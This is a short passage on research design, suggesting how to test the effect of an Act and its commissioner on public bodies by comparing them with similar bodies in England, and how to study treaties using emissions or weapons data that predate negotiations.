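More public bodies have come under the Act since it began, so researchers could compare changes in their spending with changes at similar bodies in England. They could also ask officials to record their preferred option before the commissioner gives advice, then count how often the final choice differs. For treaties, researchers need emissions or weapons data that begin well before negotiations and include countries that never joined.
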